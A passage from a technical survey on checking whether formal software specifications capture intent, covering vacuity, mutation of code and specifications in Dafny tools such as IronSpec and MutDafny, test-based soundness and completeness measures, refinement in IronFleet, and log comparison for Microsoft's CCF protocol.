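Requirements can also make each other vacuous before anyone has built a model. Suppose one requirement forbids requests while the printer warms up, and another describes the message to display if a request arrives during warm-up. The second can never apply. The usual definition of vacuity depends on whether a changed formula still holds in the system. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* points out that it isn't obvious how to define vacuity when there is no system to check. One solution is to test whether the other requirements rule out a requirement's condition. A check of more than 200 requirements for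 ten automotive components at Bosch found one vacuity in one component and none in eight others, and could not handle the tenth. This is far below IBM's 20%, but the two figures measure different things, since a model with a missing step can make a good requirement vacuous.

Vacuity has also caused trouble in deployed software. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites Notional Finance's verified smart contract, a program that manages assets on a blockchain. In January 2022 the company found a flaw in the contract that could have let someone spend the same money twice. Part of the specification was vacuous, so the proof would succeed even with faulty code, and people who inspected the contract had missed the problem.

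### Changing the code

Vacuity detection changes a property in the specification while keeping the system fixed, and a tool can also do the reverse. According to Purandare and Somenzi, both approaches measure "how snugly the properties fit the model".

Programmers have long used the second approach to judge their tests, and call it *mutation testing*. A tool makes a small change to a program, producing a *mutant*, and runs the tests on it. If every test still passes, the tests may be missing something. The same method can judge a specification, with a verifier in place of the tests. Fonseca and colleagues did this by hand when they disabled IronFleet's handling of repeated requests and found that the program still passed verification.

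Here is a correct sorting routine with the original, weak postcondition. It sorts everything after the first number and then calls another verified routine, `Insert`, to put the first number in its place:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  if |a| == 0 { return []; }
  var rest := Sort(a[1..]);
  b := Insert(a[0], rest);
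}
```

One common kind of mutation replaces a call with one of its arguments. Applying it to the last line gives `b := rest`. The mutant never inserts anything, so it returns an empty list for every input, yet Dafny accepts it. This shows the programmer that the postcondition doesn't require the output to keep the input's numbers. Once the programmer adds the line about multisets, Dafny rejects the mutant.

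Some mutants survive harmlessly because they always produce the same output as the original program. Suppose `Insert` places a new number before the first number that is at least as large, and the mutation makes it look for a strictly larger one. A second 2 now goes after the first 2 instead of before it, but the resulting list is the same. Such a mutant is called *equivalent*, and no specification of the output could or should reject it. In the routine that sorts staff records by surname, the same change might swap the two people called Jones, and the tool can't determine whether that matters.

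If a mutant passes verification, the specification allows it. But the specification may also allow a mutant that the verifier rejects. Dafny often needs hints inside the code, such as a condition that holds on every pass through a loop. A mutation can make a hint false even though the final output still meets the postcondition, and Dafny will then reject the mutant.

### Changing the specification

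The other form of mutation testing changes the specification and keeps the program and its proof the same. If the program also meets a stricter specification, the original was looser than it had to be for that program, and a reviewer should check whether this was intentional.

Suppose the tool changes `<=` to `<` in the weak postcondition. A correct sorting routine fails this mutant, but the one that always returns an empty list passes. The programmer then looks at the lists that the original allows and the mutant forbids, which are ordered lists with repeated numbers. These are acceptable, so `<=` was right. But a sorting routine that never returns a repeated number is suspicious, which should lead the programmer to the missing line.

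For a precondition, the tool looks for *less* strict versions that still let the proof succeed. If a sorting routine requires a list with `|a| > 0` and the proof also succeeds with `|a| >= 0`, the routine handles empty lists correctly and the precondition excludes them unnecessarily.

Goldweber and colleagues built this second form into IronSpec, a tool for Dafny. IronSpec changes one operator or variable name at a time, then discards uninformative mutants. For example, if a mutation stops the sorting postcondition from applying to the first number, any program that meets the original will also meet the mutant. IronSpec detects this by proving that the original implies the mutant. It also discards vacuous mutants, reruns the whole proof with each of the rest, and shows the user only the strictest of those that still pass. Specifications are much easier to compare in this way than programs,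 which is one reason to mutate specifications instead.

The tool also has a simpler *sanity checker*, which only reads the text and doesn't run the verifier. It raises a serious flag if a routine's postconditions never mention the input or never mention the output, and a lesser one if they mention only part of either. The weak sorting postcondition gets a serious flag because it doesn't mention the input. The version that requires the same *set* of values is also too weak, but it would get no flag because it mentions both lists.

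### What IronSpec found

Goldweber and colleagues tried IronSpec on 14 specifications. Six were their own small examples with deliberate errors, two were faulty examples from another group, and six belonged to real verified systems. They found ten errors in the real systems, at least one in each, and the developers confirmed all of them.

| System | What it is | Errors | Source of the first hint |
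|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat | solver for logical formulas | 2 | sanity checker |
| Eth2.0 | specification of the Ethereum blockchain | 1 | sanity checker |
| AWS Encryption SDK | Amazon's encryption library | 2 | sanity checker |
| QBFT | protocol for agreeing on new blocks | 3 | hand-written test proofs |
| Distributed Validator | protocol for sharing an Ethereum node's duties | 1 | specification mutation |
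| daisy-nfsd | file server | 1 | specification mutation |

The encryption library shows how such an error can go unnoticed. Its encryption routine returns a record with several fields, but the routine's postconditions covered only some of them. The smaller routines it calls also had postconditions, but these were not visible to programs that used the library. To confirm the error, Goldweber and colleagues replaced the encryption routine with one that ignores the message and returns a single zero byte, and the proof still succeeded. The library's real code appeared to be correct, as did the code for all five errors that the sanity checker hinted at. The danger, as with IronFleet, was that a future version could contain a bug that the proof would not catch.

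The file server's specification allowed a program that answers certain requests with an error every time. The server's developers already knew about this weakness. Finding it took one to two hours, but the mutation run took only minutes of that, and most of the time went to understanding the file server.

The sanity checker was the simplest method, at about 300 lines of code, and it found the most errors. Specification mutation provided the first hint for two errors, and took more than three hours on a cluster of 21 computers for the largest system. The comparison isn't fair, since each error counts only for the method that first pointed to it. But a developer with little time should probably begin with the sanity checker.

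Across all 14 specifications, 61 mutants survived. Goldweber and colleagues classed 13 of them, about a fifth, as false alarms because the looseness was intended. All 13 came from the real systems, which had only 25 survivors, so about half of the survivors there were false alarms. Of the other 12, three pointed to unused parts of a specification and nine to actual errors.

Most of the false alarms concerned the *adversary* in QBFT, the part of the specification that describes what a dishonest participant can do. The proof still succeeded when a mutation weakened the adversary, as expected, because a protocol that withstands a strong attacker also withstands a weak one. But in some mutants the adversary could do almost nothing, which made the testers wonder whether the original was already too weak. They wrote test proofs and found that it was, so investigating the cause of a false alarm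 can still be useful.

Specification mutation also missed a familiar error, the weak sorting postcondition that requires the output to be in order but not to keep the input's numbers. With this postcondition and a *correct* sorting routine, none of the 50 mutants survived. Goldweber and colleagues attribute this to extra loop conditions in the routine, which made the proof fail. A more basic difficulty is that changing a single operator in the line about order cannot produce the missing line about keeping the numbers. Changing the code is better suited to finding such omissions.

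### MutDafny's larger test

In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) tested code mutation on a much larger scale. They collected mutation rules from tools for other programming languages and added ten of their own, based on mistakes that Dafny programmers had corrected in public projects. These include swapping two arguments of a call and swapping neighbouring lines. MutDafny's 32 rules produced 112,810 mutants of 794 programs.

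On average, the verifier rejected 79% of a program's mutants, leaving aside those that were invalid or took too long to check. Altogether 31,515 survived. More than half of these were in routines with no postcondition, where survival is less surprising. To find out what the rest meant, Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and inspected all 284 survivors in routines that had postconditions:

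| Result of inspection | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Pointed to a weak specification | 77 |
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 |
| Unclear | 50 |

The 77 useful survivors revealed five weak specifications, each in a different program. Three of these resemble the sorting example. One routine was meant to return the elements that two arrays have in common. Its postcondition required every element of the result to be in both arrays but didn't require the result to include all the shared elements, so an empty list would satisfy it. Another routine, meant to insert a value into a search tree, had to return a valid tree, but its specification didn't require the tree to contain the new value.

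Other researchers had already found three of the five weak specifications. A language model had written four of the five programs, and many of the 794 programs are small exercises, so the results may not carry over to large systems written by experts. Still, five weak specifications in 24 files is a lot for code that had passed verification.

The inspection took one person eight hours, or about 1.7 minutes per mutant. At that rate, inspecting the 13,156 surviving mutants in routines with postconditions would take more than 370 hours. Amaral and colleagues expect developers to run the tool on each new component as they write it, which would keep the number of mutants to inspect manageable.

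More than half of the inspected survivors were equivalent mutants, which a newer tool tries to avoid showing. *DafnyCert* (2026) counts a specification as weak only if the tool finds a mutant that passes verification and a permitted input for which the mutant and the original give different outputs. An equivalent mutant can't meet this test because no such input exists.

The test proves that the specification allows two different outputs for the same input, but the author may have intended that. For example, a program asked to factor 12 can return 2 and 6 or 3 and 4. If either answer is acceptable, the specification should allow both. It would then be weak in DafnyCert's sense, but not too weak for what the author intended.

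### Errors that pass every check

A precise specification can also be wrong. Suppose people want a list with the smallest number first, but the programmer writes `b[i] >= b[j]` in the postcondition, along with the correct line about multisets. A routine that sorts every list backwards then passes all the checks. There is no contradiction, because every input has an acceptable output. The sanity checker flags nothing, because the postcondition mentions both the input and the output. The postcondition also allows exactly one output for each input, so the verifier will reject any mutant of the code that changes the result, and no program can meet a stricter version.

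These checks can also miss a false belief about the world. The rule for the spoilers in the Warsaw accident was consistent, and it specified exactly when the spoilers could open. It wasn't vacuous, because its conditions arise on almost every landing. The error was in the assumption about landed aircraft. A model checker could have exposed it only if someone had thought to include a landing on one wheel in the model.

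## Checking a specification with examples and generated tests

A postcondition that requires the wrong sort order can pass every automatic check, but anyone who sees it accept [3,2,1] as the sorted form of [2,3,1] will know that it is wrong. Many validation methods therefore have a tool work out what the specification means for one concrete case, and a person judges that case instead of the formula. The person has to know what the system is for, but doesn't have to read logic. Checking one case reveals little about the others, so these methods depend heavily on which cases people look at.

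### Instances and executions

Alloy, the tool Zave used on Chord, can search for a violation of a property. It can also display *instances*, cases that satisfy the specification, so that users can see whether they look right.

An author formalizing the rule "everyone with access to the laboratory has had training" might mistakenly write "and" in place of "if ... then". Suppose the user then asks Alloy for instances with exactly two people. Each person may or may not have access and may or may not have had training, which makes four possibilities per person and 16 for the pair. The intended rule forbids only access without training, so it allows three possibilities per person and nine for the pair. The faulty formula allows just one, in which both people have access and training. Alloy will display that instance, which looks correct because the intended rule also allows it.

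The mistake is visible only in cases that the formula excludes, such as a visitor with neither access nor training. The same is true of any specification that is too strong but not too weak, because every case it allows is acceptable. Alloy users can see excluded cases by asking for instances of the formula's negation. Dyer and colleagues (2022) found that such cases help people who use tools of this kind in some settings. It was less clear whether seeing several instances at once helped.

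People can step through a model of a system that changes over time. ProB, a tool for the formal language B and several related notations, shows the current state and lists the events that can happen next. The user picks one, and ProB computes the new state and list. In a model of the Tokeneer door, for example, someone could admit a visitor, let the door close, have the station reject the next person's card, and notice that "open the door" is still on the list. In the printer model without requests, "request" would never appear on the list.

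Stepping through a model is a good way to find unexpected behavior, but the user sees only the paths they choose. Alloy searches only cases up to the size the user sets. The sequence that splits a Chord network in two involves four computers, so a search limited to three could not have found it.

### Tests as small theorems

An ordinary unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected answer. In Kiniry, Zimmerman and Hyland's *Testing Library Specifications by Verifying Conformance Tests*, nobody has to run the test. Instead, a verifier tries to prove from the specification alone that the test would pass. For the sorting routine, such a test looks like this in Dafny:

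```
method TestSort()
{
  var b := Sort([2, 1, 2]);
  assert b == [1, 2, 2];
}
```

When Dafny verifies `TestSort`, it uses the postcondition of `Sort` and ignores its body. The weak postcondition allows the empty list, so the proof fails. The full postcondition implies the assertion, although Dafny may need a few hints to find the proof.

Kiniry and colleagues define a specification's *utility* as the share of tests that the verifier can prove. They wanted to measure this for Java's standard library, whose specifications other people rely on to verify their own programs. The library's `getChars` routine copies part of a string into an array. Its code has seven statements, but the specification they derived from the documentation takes 23 lines, mostly because the positions can be out of range in many ways. Java's official test suite has nine tests for this routine, in about 450 lines of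 code.

The tests must come from someone who was not looking at the specification. Some tools generate tests by turning the specification into a check on the program's output. Kiniry and colleagues point out that a program passes these tests exactly when it meets the specification, even a trivial one, so the tests can't show whether the specification is useful.

Tests that should *fail* to verify are also useful. If a routine must not accept an empty list, a test that calls it with one should violate the precondition. If the test verifies, the precondition is too weak. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a tool that tries to verify each of these negative tests in turn and reports any that succeed to the language model that wrote the specification. Four programs had preconditions that were too weak or postconditions that were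 too strong, and the model corrected all four.

A test that requires a proof of one exact output can be too strict. If a specification deliberately allows two factorisations of 12, no verifier could prove that the answer is 2 and 6. The test would have to assert something that is true of every acceptable answer.

### Two measures based on tests

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) avoids this difficulty by supplying the output and checking whether the postcondition accepts it. Let T be a set of tests, each consisting of an input x and a correct output y, and let S(x) again be the set of outputs that the specification allows for x.

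- The specification is *sound* on T if y is in S(x) for every test in T.
- To measure *completeness*, a tool alters each correct output in several ways. Completeness is the number of altered outputs outside S(x), divided by the number of altered outputs.

If the expected answers are right and the altered ones are wrong, an unsound specification is too strong for at least one input, and a specification with completeness below 1 is too weak for at least one input. Some researchers, including those who built the Verus tools described below, swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete".

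Lahiri's main example is a routine that returns the elements two arrays have in common, the same one that Amaral and colleagues later flagged by mutating its code. GPT-4 had written the specification, and the researchers who published it had reviewed it by hand and labelled it "strong". Here it is with lists in place of arrays:

```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> x in a && x in b
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] != result[j]
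```

The first line requires everything in the result to be in both inputs, and the second forbids repeats. Lahiri had three tests for this routine. His tool alters a list by dropping an element or inserting a random number, up to five times per test. The altered outputs below are one possible selection:

| Inputs | Correct output | Altered outputs |
|---|---|---|
| [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10] | [4,5] | [4], [5], [9,4,5], [4,8,5], [4,5,1] |
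| [1,2,3,4] and [5,4,3,7] | [3,4] | [3], [4], [9,3,4], [3,8,4], [3,4,1] |
| [11,12,14,13] and [17,15,14,13] | [13,14] | [13], [14], [9,13,14], [13,8,14], [13,14,1] |

The specification accepts all three correct outputs, so it is sound on these tests. It rejects every altered output with an inserted number, because that number is not in both inputs. But it accepts [4] and [5] in the first row, and the two shortened lists in each of the other rows, because it doesn't require the result to contain *all* the common elements. Completeness is therefore 9/15, or 0.6, the same score that Lahiri's tool gave.

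*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) excludes these shortened lists and the empty one by replacing the implication `==>` in the first line with the equivalence `<==>`, so an element is in the result exactly when it is in both inputs.

| Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Altered outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| `true` | 3 of 3 | 0 of 15 |
| Original, with `==>` | 3 of 3 | 9 of 15 |
| Repaired, with `<==>` | 3 of 3 | 15 of 15 |
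| "The result has exactly two elements" | 3 of 3 | 15 of 15 |

The first row shows why soundness isn't enough. A postcondition that is always true accepts everything, so it scores 1.0 on the first measure and 0.0 on the second. *Spec-Harness* (2026) makes the same point.

The last row shows that a perfect score on both isn't enough either. That postcondition never mentions the inputs. It scores perfectly because all three correct outputs happen to have two elements, and dropping or inserting an element always changes the length. A fourth test with the lists [1,2] and [3,4] would expose it, because they share no elements and the postcondition rejects the correct output, an empty list. Replacing a number in an output, such as turning [4,5] into [4,9], would also expose it. Lahiri later wrote that altered outputs should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make.

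For each test in the 2024 study, Lahiri's tool wrote a small Dafny program that fixed the inputs and set the result to the output in question, then used a verifier to try to prove the postcondition. This works even for postconditions that a computer cannot run, such as those that quantify over every integer. However, a verifier sometimes fails to prove a true statement, so a failed proof doesn't guarantee that the postcondition rejects an altered output. Lahiri measured completeness only after the verifier had proved the postcondition for all the correct outputs. He conjectured that a later failure usually means the postcondition does reject the altered output, since only the numbers have changed.

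He checked 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. His simple program for reading Dafny files couldn't read some of the others, and some were hard for the verifier. To prove that 97 is prime, for instance, Dafny has to check every smaller number that might divide it.

With a few exceptions, specifications that people had labelled "strong" scored above 0.66 and those labelled "weak" scored below it. At least two of the exceptions, besides the common-elements example, were real errors. One specification was meant to define the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the result be at least as large as every difference. For [2,7,4], the correct answer is 5, but the specification would also accept 1,000.

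### Running the postcondition

If a postcondition is executable, running it is simpler than proving anything about it. The computer evaluates it on correct and incorrect outputs and returns "true" or "false" for each. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) extended Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, so that it can compile many specifications into ordinary code. They test preconditions the same way, with valid and invalid inputs.

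They illustrate this with a routine that searches a sorted list for a number k and returns the first position where k occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if k isn't there. Each of these faulty specifications fails a different kind of test:

| Mistake | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the last | It rejects the valid list [10,20,20,20,30] |
| The precondition checks only the list's length | It accepts [3,2,3], which isn't sorted |
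| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | It rejects the correct answer when k is 24 and the list is [10,20,20,20,30] |
| The postcondition allows any position where k occurs | It accepts 3 when k is 20 in the same list, though the first 20 is at position 1 |

Most test suites contain only the first and third kinds, valid inputs and their correct outputs, so they can't reveal that a specification is too weak. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, tested postconditions that five language models wrote for 420 routines from real Python and Java projects. They ran each postcondition on the original routine and on about two dozen versions of it with planted faults. For most of the models, fewer than half of the postconditions that passed on the original also caught every faulty version.

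Many natural ways of writing a postcondition are not executable. For example, "No integer outside the result is in both lists" refers to infinitely many integers, although a program could check it by looking only at the numbers in the two lists. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pairs the readable version in Lean with an executable one and proves that the two agree on all valid inputs, so testing the executable version also tests the readable one.

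An automated pipeline had produced such pairs for 3,037 programming problems, and all of them had passed their tests and a review by language models. When Wang and colleagues tried to prove that the two versions agreed, they found errors in 31 problems. In 19 of these, the mistake was in the readable version, which no test runs.

### Examples that separate two readings

None of Lahiri's three tests has a repeated number in its inputs, so they can't show how to handle repeats. If the inputs are [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the common elements could be [2], if we treat the lists as sets, or [2,2], if we count how often each number occurs. More tests without repeats would not help. Neither would a test with the inputs [1,2,2] and [2,3], because both readings give [2].

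Given two candidate specifications S₁ and S₂, a solver can search for an input x and an output y such that exactly one of S₁(x) and S₂(x) contains y. In this example it might return the inputs [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] with the output [2,2]. The user then says whether [2,2] is acceptable, and the answer eliminates one candidate. With eight candidates, three such questions are enough if each one eliminates half of those that remain.

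Another way is to run two programs on many inputs and look for a difference, as *DafnyCert* does with a program and its mutants. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, generates several programs from the same request and looks for inputs that give different outputs. It then shows the user a test, and the user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined". The "undefined" answer is useful for inputs that should never occur, since they suggest a missing precondition. In a small study, developers judged AI-written code more accurately when they used TiCoder.

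Requests that sound clear can have more than one meaning. "Remove duplicates" applied to [1,2,3,2,4] could mean keeping one 2, which gives [1,2,3,4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. In the 2024 collection, the request had the second meaning, but GPT-4 wrote a specification for the first. A test with a repeated number exposes the mistake, but someone who reads the specification with the first meaning in mind will miss it.

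The method can only distinguish between readings that a person or program has proposed. If every candidate for the common-elements routine contains the faulty implication, the solver may find differences in how they treat repeats or order, but none of the candidates will be right.

### Generated tests at Amazon

Dafny programmers usually translate their verified code into another language before using it, and the code often calls libraries that nobody has verified. The programmer writes a specification for each such library, which Dafny assumes is correct without checking it. If the specification is wrong, every proof that relies on it may be worthless.

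Fedchin, Dean and colleagues, in *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny*, describe tools that generate tests for this situation. Their method reuses the `assert false` trick that reveals contradictory preconditions:

1. The tool inserts `assert false` in some branch of the program.
2. The verifier tries to prove it and fails. Its counterexample contains an input that leads to that branch.
3. The tool turns this input into a unit test, with the routine's postcondition as the check on the output.
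4. It repeats this for branches that no test has reached yet, translates everything into C#, and runs the tests.

If a library doesn't behave as its specification requires, one of these tests may fail. Fedchin and colleagues, several of whom worked at Amazon, tried the tools on Amazon's encryption library and on a library of Dafny utilities. The generated tests ran 62% of the statements and 58% of the branches in the encryption library's translated code, and 79% and 84% in the utilities. The encryption library's developers wanted their handwritten tests to run 80% of statements and 35% of branches.

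These percentages measure how much code the tests ran, not how many specification errors they found. The tests' expected results also come from the postconditions, so the tests have the weakness that Kiniry and colleagues warned about. For example, tests made from the encryption library's postconditions would pass regardless of the values in the output fields that IronSpec found unconstrained. Such tests can reveal mismatches between the specification and the running code, but a person still has to supply the expected answers to check whether the specification expresses the intent.

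### Wrong answers and missing cases

People get expected answers wrong too. In three of the specifications Lahiri checked, the expected output failed the soundness test because the tests were wrong. The researchers who prepared the collection had made mistakes copying the tests from Python. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. A failed test shows only that the example and the specification disagree, so somebody has to look at both to decide which is wrong.

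A mistake is harder to catch when the readable and executable versions of a specification both contain it, because then no test fails. Experts who reviewed 300 of the *AuXSpec* problems found nine in which the two versions agreed but shared a misunderstanding of the problem. The tests and the language models had missed these.

Passing a set of tests is also weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI-written specifications whose programs had already passed verification. Tests on particular inputs and outputs rejected 23.6% of them. A verifier could prove only 63.2% of the rest equivalent to a reference specification. The tests did not settle whether the other 36.8% were correct. Some may be, since the verifier may have missed a proof and some of the references were themselves doubtful.

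More varied tests help reviewers find faults. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors can try to "hack" a rival's solution by finding an input that breaks it. These inputs revealed faults in specifications that had passed all the official tests. The competitors had a reason to look for unusual cases, and each was attacking a program that someone had believed to be correct. Most engineers don't have a similar source of tests for their own work.

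A tool can sometimes produce a case nobody thought of, but people may not see what it means. The spoiler rule on the Airbus at Warsaw depended on whether each of the two shock absorbers was compressed and whether the wheels on each side were turning fast enough. A tool could instantly list all 16 combinations of these four conditions. The rule kept the spoilers locked in nine of them, including the one where only the right shock absorber was compressed and neither set of wheels was up to speed. An engineer who saw that case might well have approved it, thinking of an aircraft that bounces. To object, the engineer would have had to realise that the same four signals could persist for several seconds after a real landing.

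## Refinement and independent second specifications

Examples test a specification one case at a time. Another approach is to use a tool to prove how the specification relates to a second formal specification. If the second is much shorter, people can read it in place of the first. If a different author wrote it, any disagreement between the two may point to a mistake.

### What refinement requires

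A detailed description *refines* an abstract one if the abstract one allows everything that the detailed one can do. The usual proof needs a function f that takes each state of the detailed system to a state of the abstract system, and it has to establish three things:

1. If s is a starting state of the detailed system, f(s) is a starting state of the abstract one.
2. Whenever the detailed system can step from s to s′, either the abstract system can step from f(s) to f(s′), or f(s) and f(s′) are the same, so that the abstract system takes no step.
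3. Whatever people outside the system can observe in s agrees with f(s).

Some versions also let one detailed step match several abstract steps in a row. The third condition is easy to overlook, but without it f could map every detailed state to the same abstract state. Every step would then count as "no step", and any system would pass.

Take a counter. In the abstract description it is a single number n, which starts at 0. The only step adds 1, and anyone who reads the counter gets n. The detailed system keeps two copies, a and b, on different computers in case one fails. To add 1, it first updates a and then copies the new value to b. Clients may read either copy. Let f(a, b) = a, so that the first copy represents the abstract counter:

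| Event | a, b afterwards | Abstract n | Matching abstract event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0 | start |
| Update the first copy | 1, 0 | 1 | add 1 |
| A client reads the second copy and gets 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | none, because a read must return 1 |
| Update the second copy | 1, 1 | 1 | no step |

The proof fails at the third event. Choosing f(a, b) = b doesn't help, because a client who reads the *first* copy at that moment gets 1 while the abstract counter is still at 0. No other function works either, since f(1, 0) would have to be both 0 and 1.

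The programmer can repair the system by letting clients read only the first copy, or by rejecting reads from the second copy while the two differ. The proof then succeeds with f(a, b) = a. It would also succeed if the programmer changed the abstract description to let reads return old values, but that would change what the system guarantees. An old value is harmless if the counter records visits to a web page, but if it records how many seats an airline has sold, the airline may sell the same seat twice.

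### IronFleet's layers

In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2015) used refinement to build the system whose bugs Fonseca and colleagues later studied, along with IronKV, a store that spreads its data over several machines. Each system has three layers. The top layer describes the service as if it ran on one machine, the middle layer describes a protocol in which several machines exchange messages, and the bottom layer is the program. One function maps program states to protocol states and another maps protocol states to top-level states, so applying them in turn maps each program state to a top-level state.

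Their teaching example is a lock that passes between machines. At the top level, the state is just a list of the machines that have held the lock, in order. The list starts with one machine, and the only step adds another to the end. The rule for visible behavior is that any message claiming the lock for turn n must come from the nth machine on the list.

Hawblitzel and colleagues write that a sceptic can easily conclude from this that two machines never hold the lock at once. I think that depends on what "at once" means. The rule determines who may claim each turn, but the network can delay messages, so a claim to turn 3 may arrive after turn 4 has begun. If the lock protects a printer that accepts every claim without comparing turn numbers, two machines could use it at the same time. A reader can notice this much more easily in a specification of a few lines than in the program.

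The line counts show how much reading refinement can save:

| Text | Lines |
|---|---|
| Top-level specification of IronKV | 34 |
| Top-level specification of the replicated service | 85 |
| Everything classed as specification, for both systems | 1,400 |
| Executable code | 5,114 |
| Proof | 39,253 |

Dafny checks the proof, so nobody has to review it for mistakes. But a reviewer who reads only the two top-level specifications skips most of the text the result depends on. The 1,400 lines include 591 for the interface to the network and the operating system, which Dafny assumes to be correct. The reviewer also has to read the main loop that each machine runs and the statement of the theorem that connects this loop to the top level.

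### Errors at the top and systems that do nothing

Refinement passes errors in the top-level specification down to every layer below. If the abstract counter could go up by any amount, a program that adds 2 for every request would refine it. Verification missed the gap in IronFleet's specification concerning repeated requests for the same reason. An error is easier to notice when the top level forbids something useful that the detailed system does, because the proof fails and somebody has to find out why.

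The three conditions also never require anything to happen. A counter that ignores every request to add 1 still refines the abstract counter. It starts at 0 as it should, takes no steps that could break the second condition, and returns the abstract counter's value, 0, on every read. Similarly, a lock service whose first machine keeps the lock forever refines its abstract specification.

A specification of this kind covers only what a system must not do, so Hawblitzel and colleagues specify progress separately. For the lock, they require that for every machine and every moment there be a later moment when that machine holds the lock. In temporal logic:

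`always(eventually(machine h holds the lock))`, for every machine h

The replicated service must eventually reply to a client that keeps sending a request. No such service can guarantee this on an arbitrarily bad network, so the specification assumes that enough servers keep running without exhausting their memory, that their clocks stay within some limit of the true time, and that messages between them eventually start to arrive within some fixed delay. The part of the specification that deals with progress is 167 lines long, about twice the length of the top-level description it supplements. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a reply after a year would satisfy the requirement.

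### Comparing a specification with logs

Many teams prove or model-check a protocol and then write the program by hand. MIT's *6.5840 2026 Lecture 15* (2026) describes a hypothetical student who claims that his program has no bugs because it passed all the tests and the protocol has a published proof. According to the notes, the tests are incomplete, the proof could be wrong, and even a correct proof would not be about his code.

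Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) was in a similar position. It is a platform for services that keep a tamper-proof record on several servers, with about 63,000 lines of C++ and a protocol that its developers had adapted from Raft. They did not want to rewrite it for a verifier. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of CCF’s Distributed Consensus and Consistency Protocols*, describe how they wrote a TLA+ specification of the protocol and compared it with what the code does:

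1. They added 15 log statements to record messages sent and received, and changes in a server's role, such as becoming leader.
2. They ran tests in which a driver controls several servers and can delay, reorder or drop their messages. A single clock fixed the order of events.
3. They wrote a second TLA+ specification, of nearly 400 lines, that permits a step of the first only if it fits the next line of the log.
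4. A model checker searched for a behaviour of the specification that fits the whole log.

This resembles a refinement proof for one run at a time, and events and steps again don't always match one to one. When a server receives a message from a newer leader, the code updates the server's record of who leads and handles the message in a single step, but the specification uses two, so the comparison joins them. Sending a reply appears in the log but changes nothing in the specification, so it matches no step. Lost messages don't appear in the log, so the comparison allows messages to disappear before any step.

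If no behaviour fits, a log statement may be wrong, or the team may have matched the log to the specification badly. Otherwise the specification and the code differ, but the comparison doesn't show which is at fault. In one case, they differed over a number that the leader keeps for each follower, which records how much of the follower's log is known to match the leader's. When a follower rejected a message, the specification left this number unchanged but the code could lower it. The team first changed one line of the specification to agree with the code. They then explored the new specification's behaviours at random and found a sequence of 34 states that violated one of its main safety properties. A test confirmed that the code had the same fault, so the original specification had been right.

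Howard and colleagues list six serious errors in CCF's protocol, all of which they fixed before any customer reported a problem:

| Error in the code | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| Elections counted the votes of old and new members together | exhaustive search of the specification |
| A leader could commit entries from an earlier leader's term too soon | reading the specification and code side by side |
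| A leader could commit entries after a follower's rejection | comparison with logs, then random exploration |
| A follower could delete committed entries | comparison with logs |
| A follower could acknowledge entries it had not checked | work on the previous error |
| A departing server could stop responding too early | random exploration, once the specification was more realistic |

The first error shows why reviewers need to run a search on a short specification as well as read it. Suppose a group of servers is changing from A, B and C to C, D, E, F and G. A new leader should need a majority in both the old group and the new one. The code required only a majority of all seven servers, so D, E, F and G could elect a leader without any votes from the old group, while A and B, a majority of the old group, could elect another. The fault had caused no trouble in practice because operators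 always added or removed one server at a time.

Existing tests had already triggered the fourth error, but their assertions were too weak to detect it. The comparison detected it because it checks every logged state.

Howard and colleagues also corrected safety violations that existed only in the specification. Different people had written the specification and the code, and they had understood the protocol differently. During this work the main specification changed 107 times.

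A separate specification described what clients can observe, and required that a read see every write whose result a client had already received, provided both the read and the write are eventually committed. A model checker took four seconds to find a counterexample. As with the two-copy counter, the read can miss the latest write, here because a replaced leader that hasn't yet stepped down answers it without knowing about that write. The team decided that a weaker guarantee was enough for most applications, kept the behaviour and set out to explain it more clearly to developers.

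Comparing logs takes much less work than a proof. The logging took about a day, and the rest took about two months of one engineer's time, mostly spent improving the model checker and tracing the causes of mismatches. But the comparison covers only the runs that the tests produce and the values in the log. CCF's logs, for example, record how many entries each server holds but not the entries themselves. A team that keeps adjusting its specification to match the code may also copy the code's mistakes into it. The team found the mistake in the follower's rejection because it had stated the safety property separately and left that property unchanged.

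### Specifications that programs rely on

Often one programmer writes the routine that has to meet a specification, and others write programs that rely on it. In *Position paper*, Appel, Beringer and colleagues introduce a research project on specifications that connect verified components in this way. They call a specification *two-sided* if both its implementers and its users have used it in proofs.

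The two sides tend to catch opposite errors. An implementer is likely to notice a specification that is too strong, and a user one that is too weak, because the user's proof then lacks a fact it needs. Here is a routine that uses `Sort` to find the smallest number in a list:

```
method Smallest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a && forall x :: x in a ==> m <= x
{
  var b := Sort(a);
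  m := b[0];
}
```

If the postcondition of `Sort` requires only that the output be in order, Dafny will reject `Smallest`, because *b* could be empty and have no first number. Dafny will also reject `Smallest` if the postcondition has `>=` instead of `<=`, because the first number would then be the largest. None of the automatic checks for contradiction, vacuity or weakness caught that mistake, but Dafny catches it when verifying code that relies on `Sort` to put the smallest number first.

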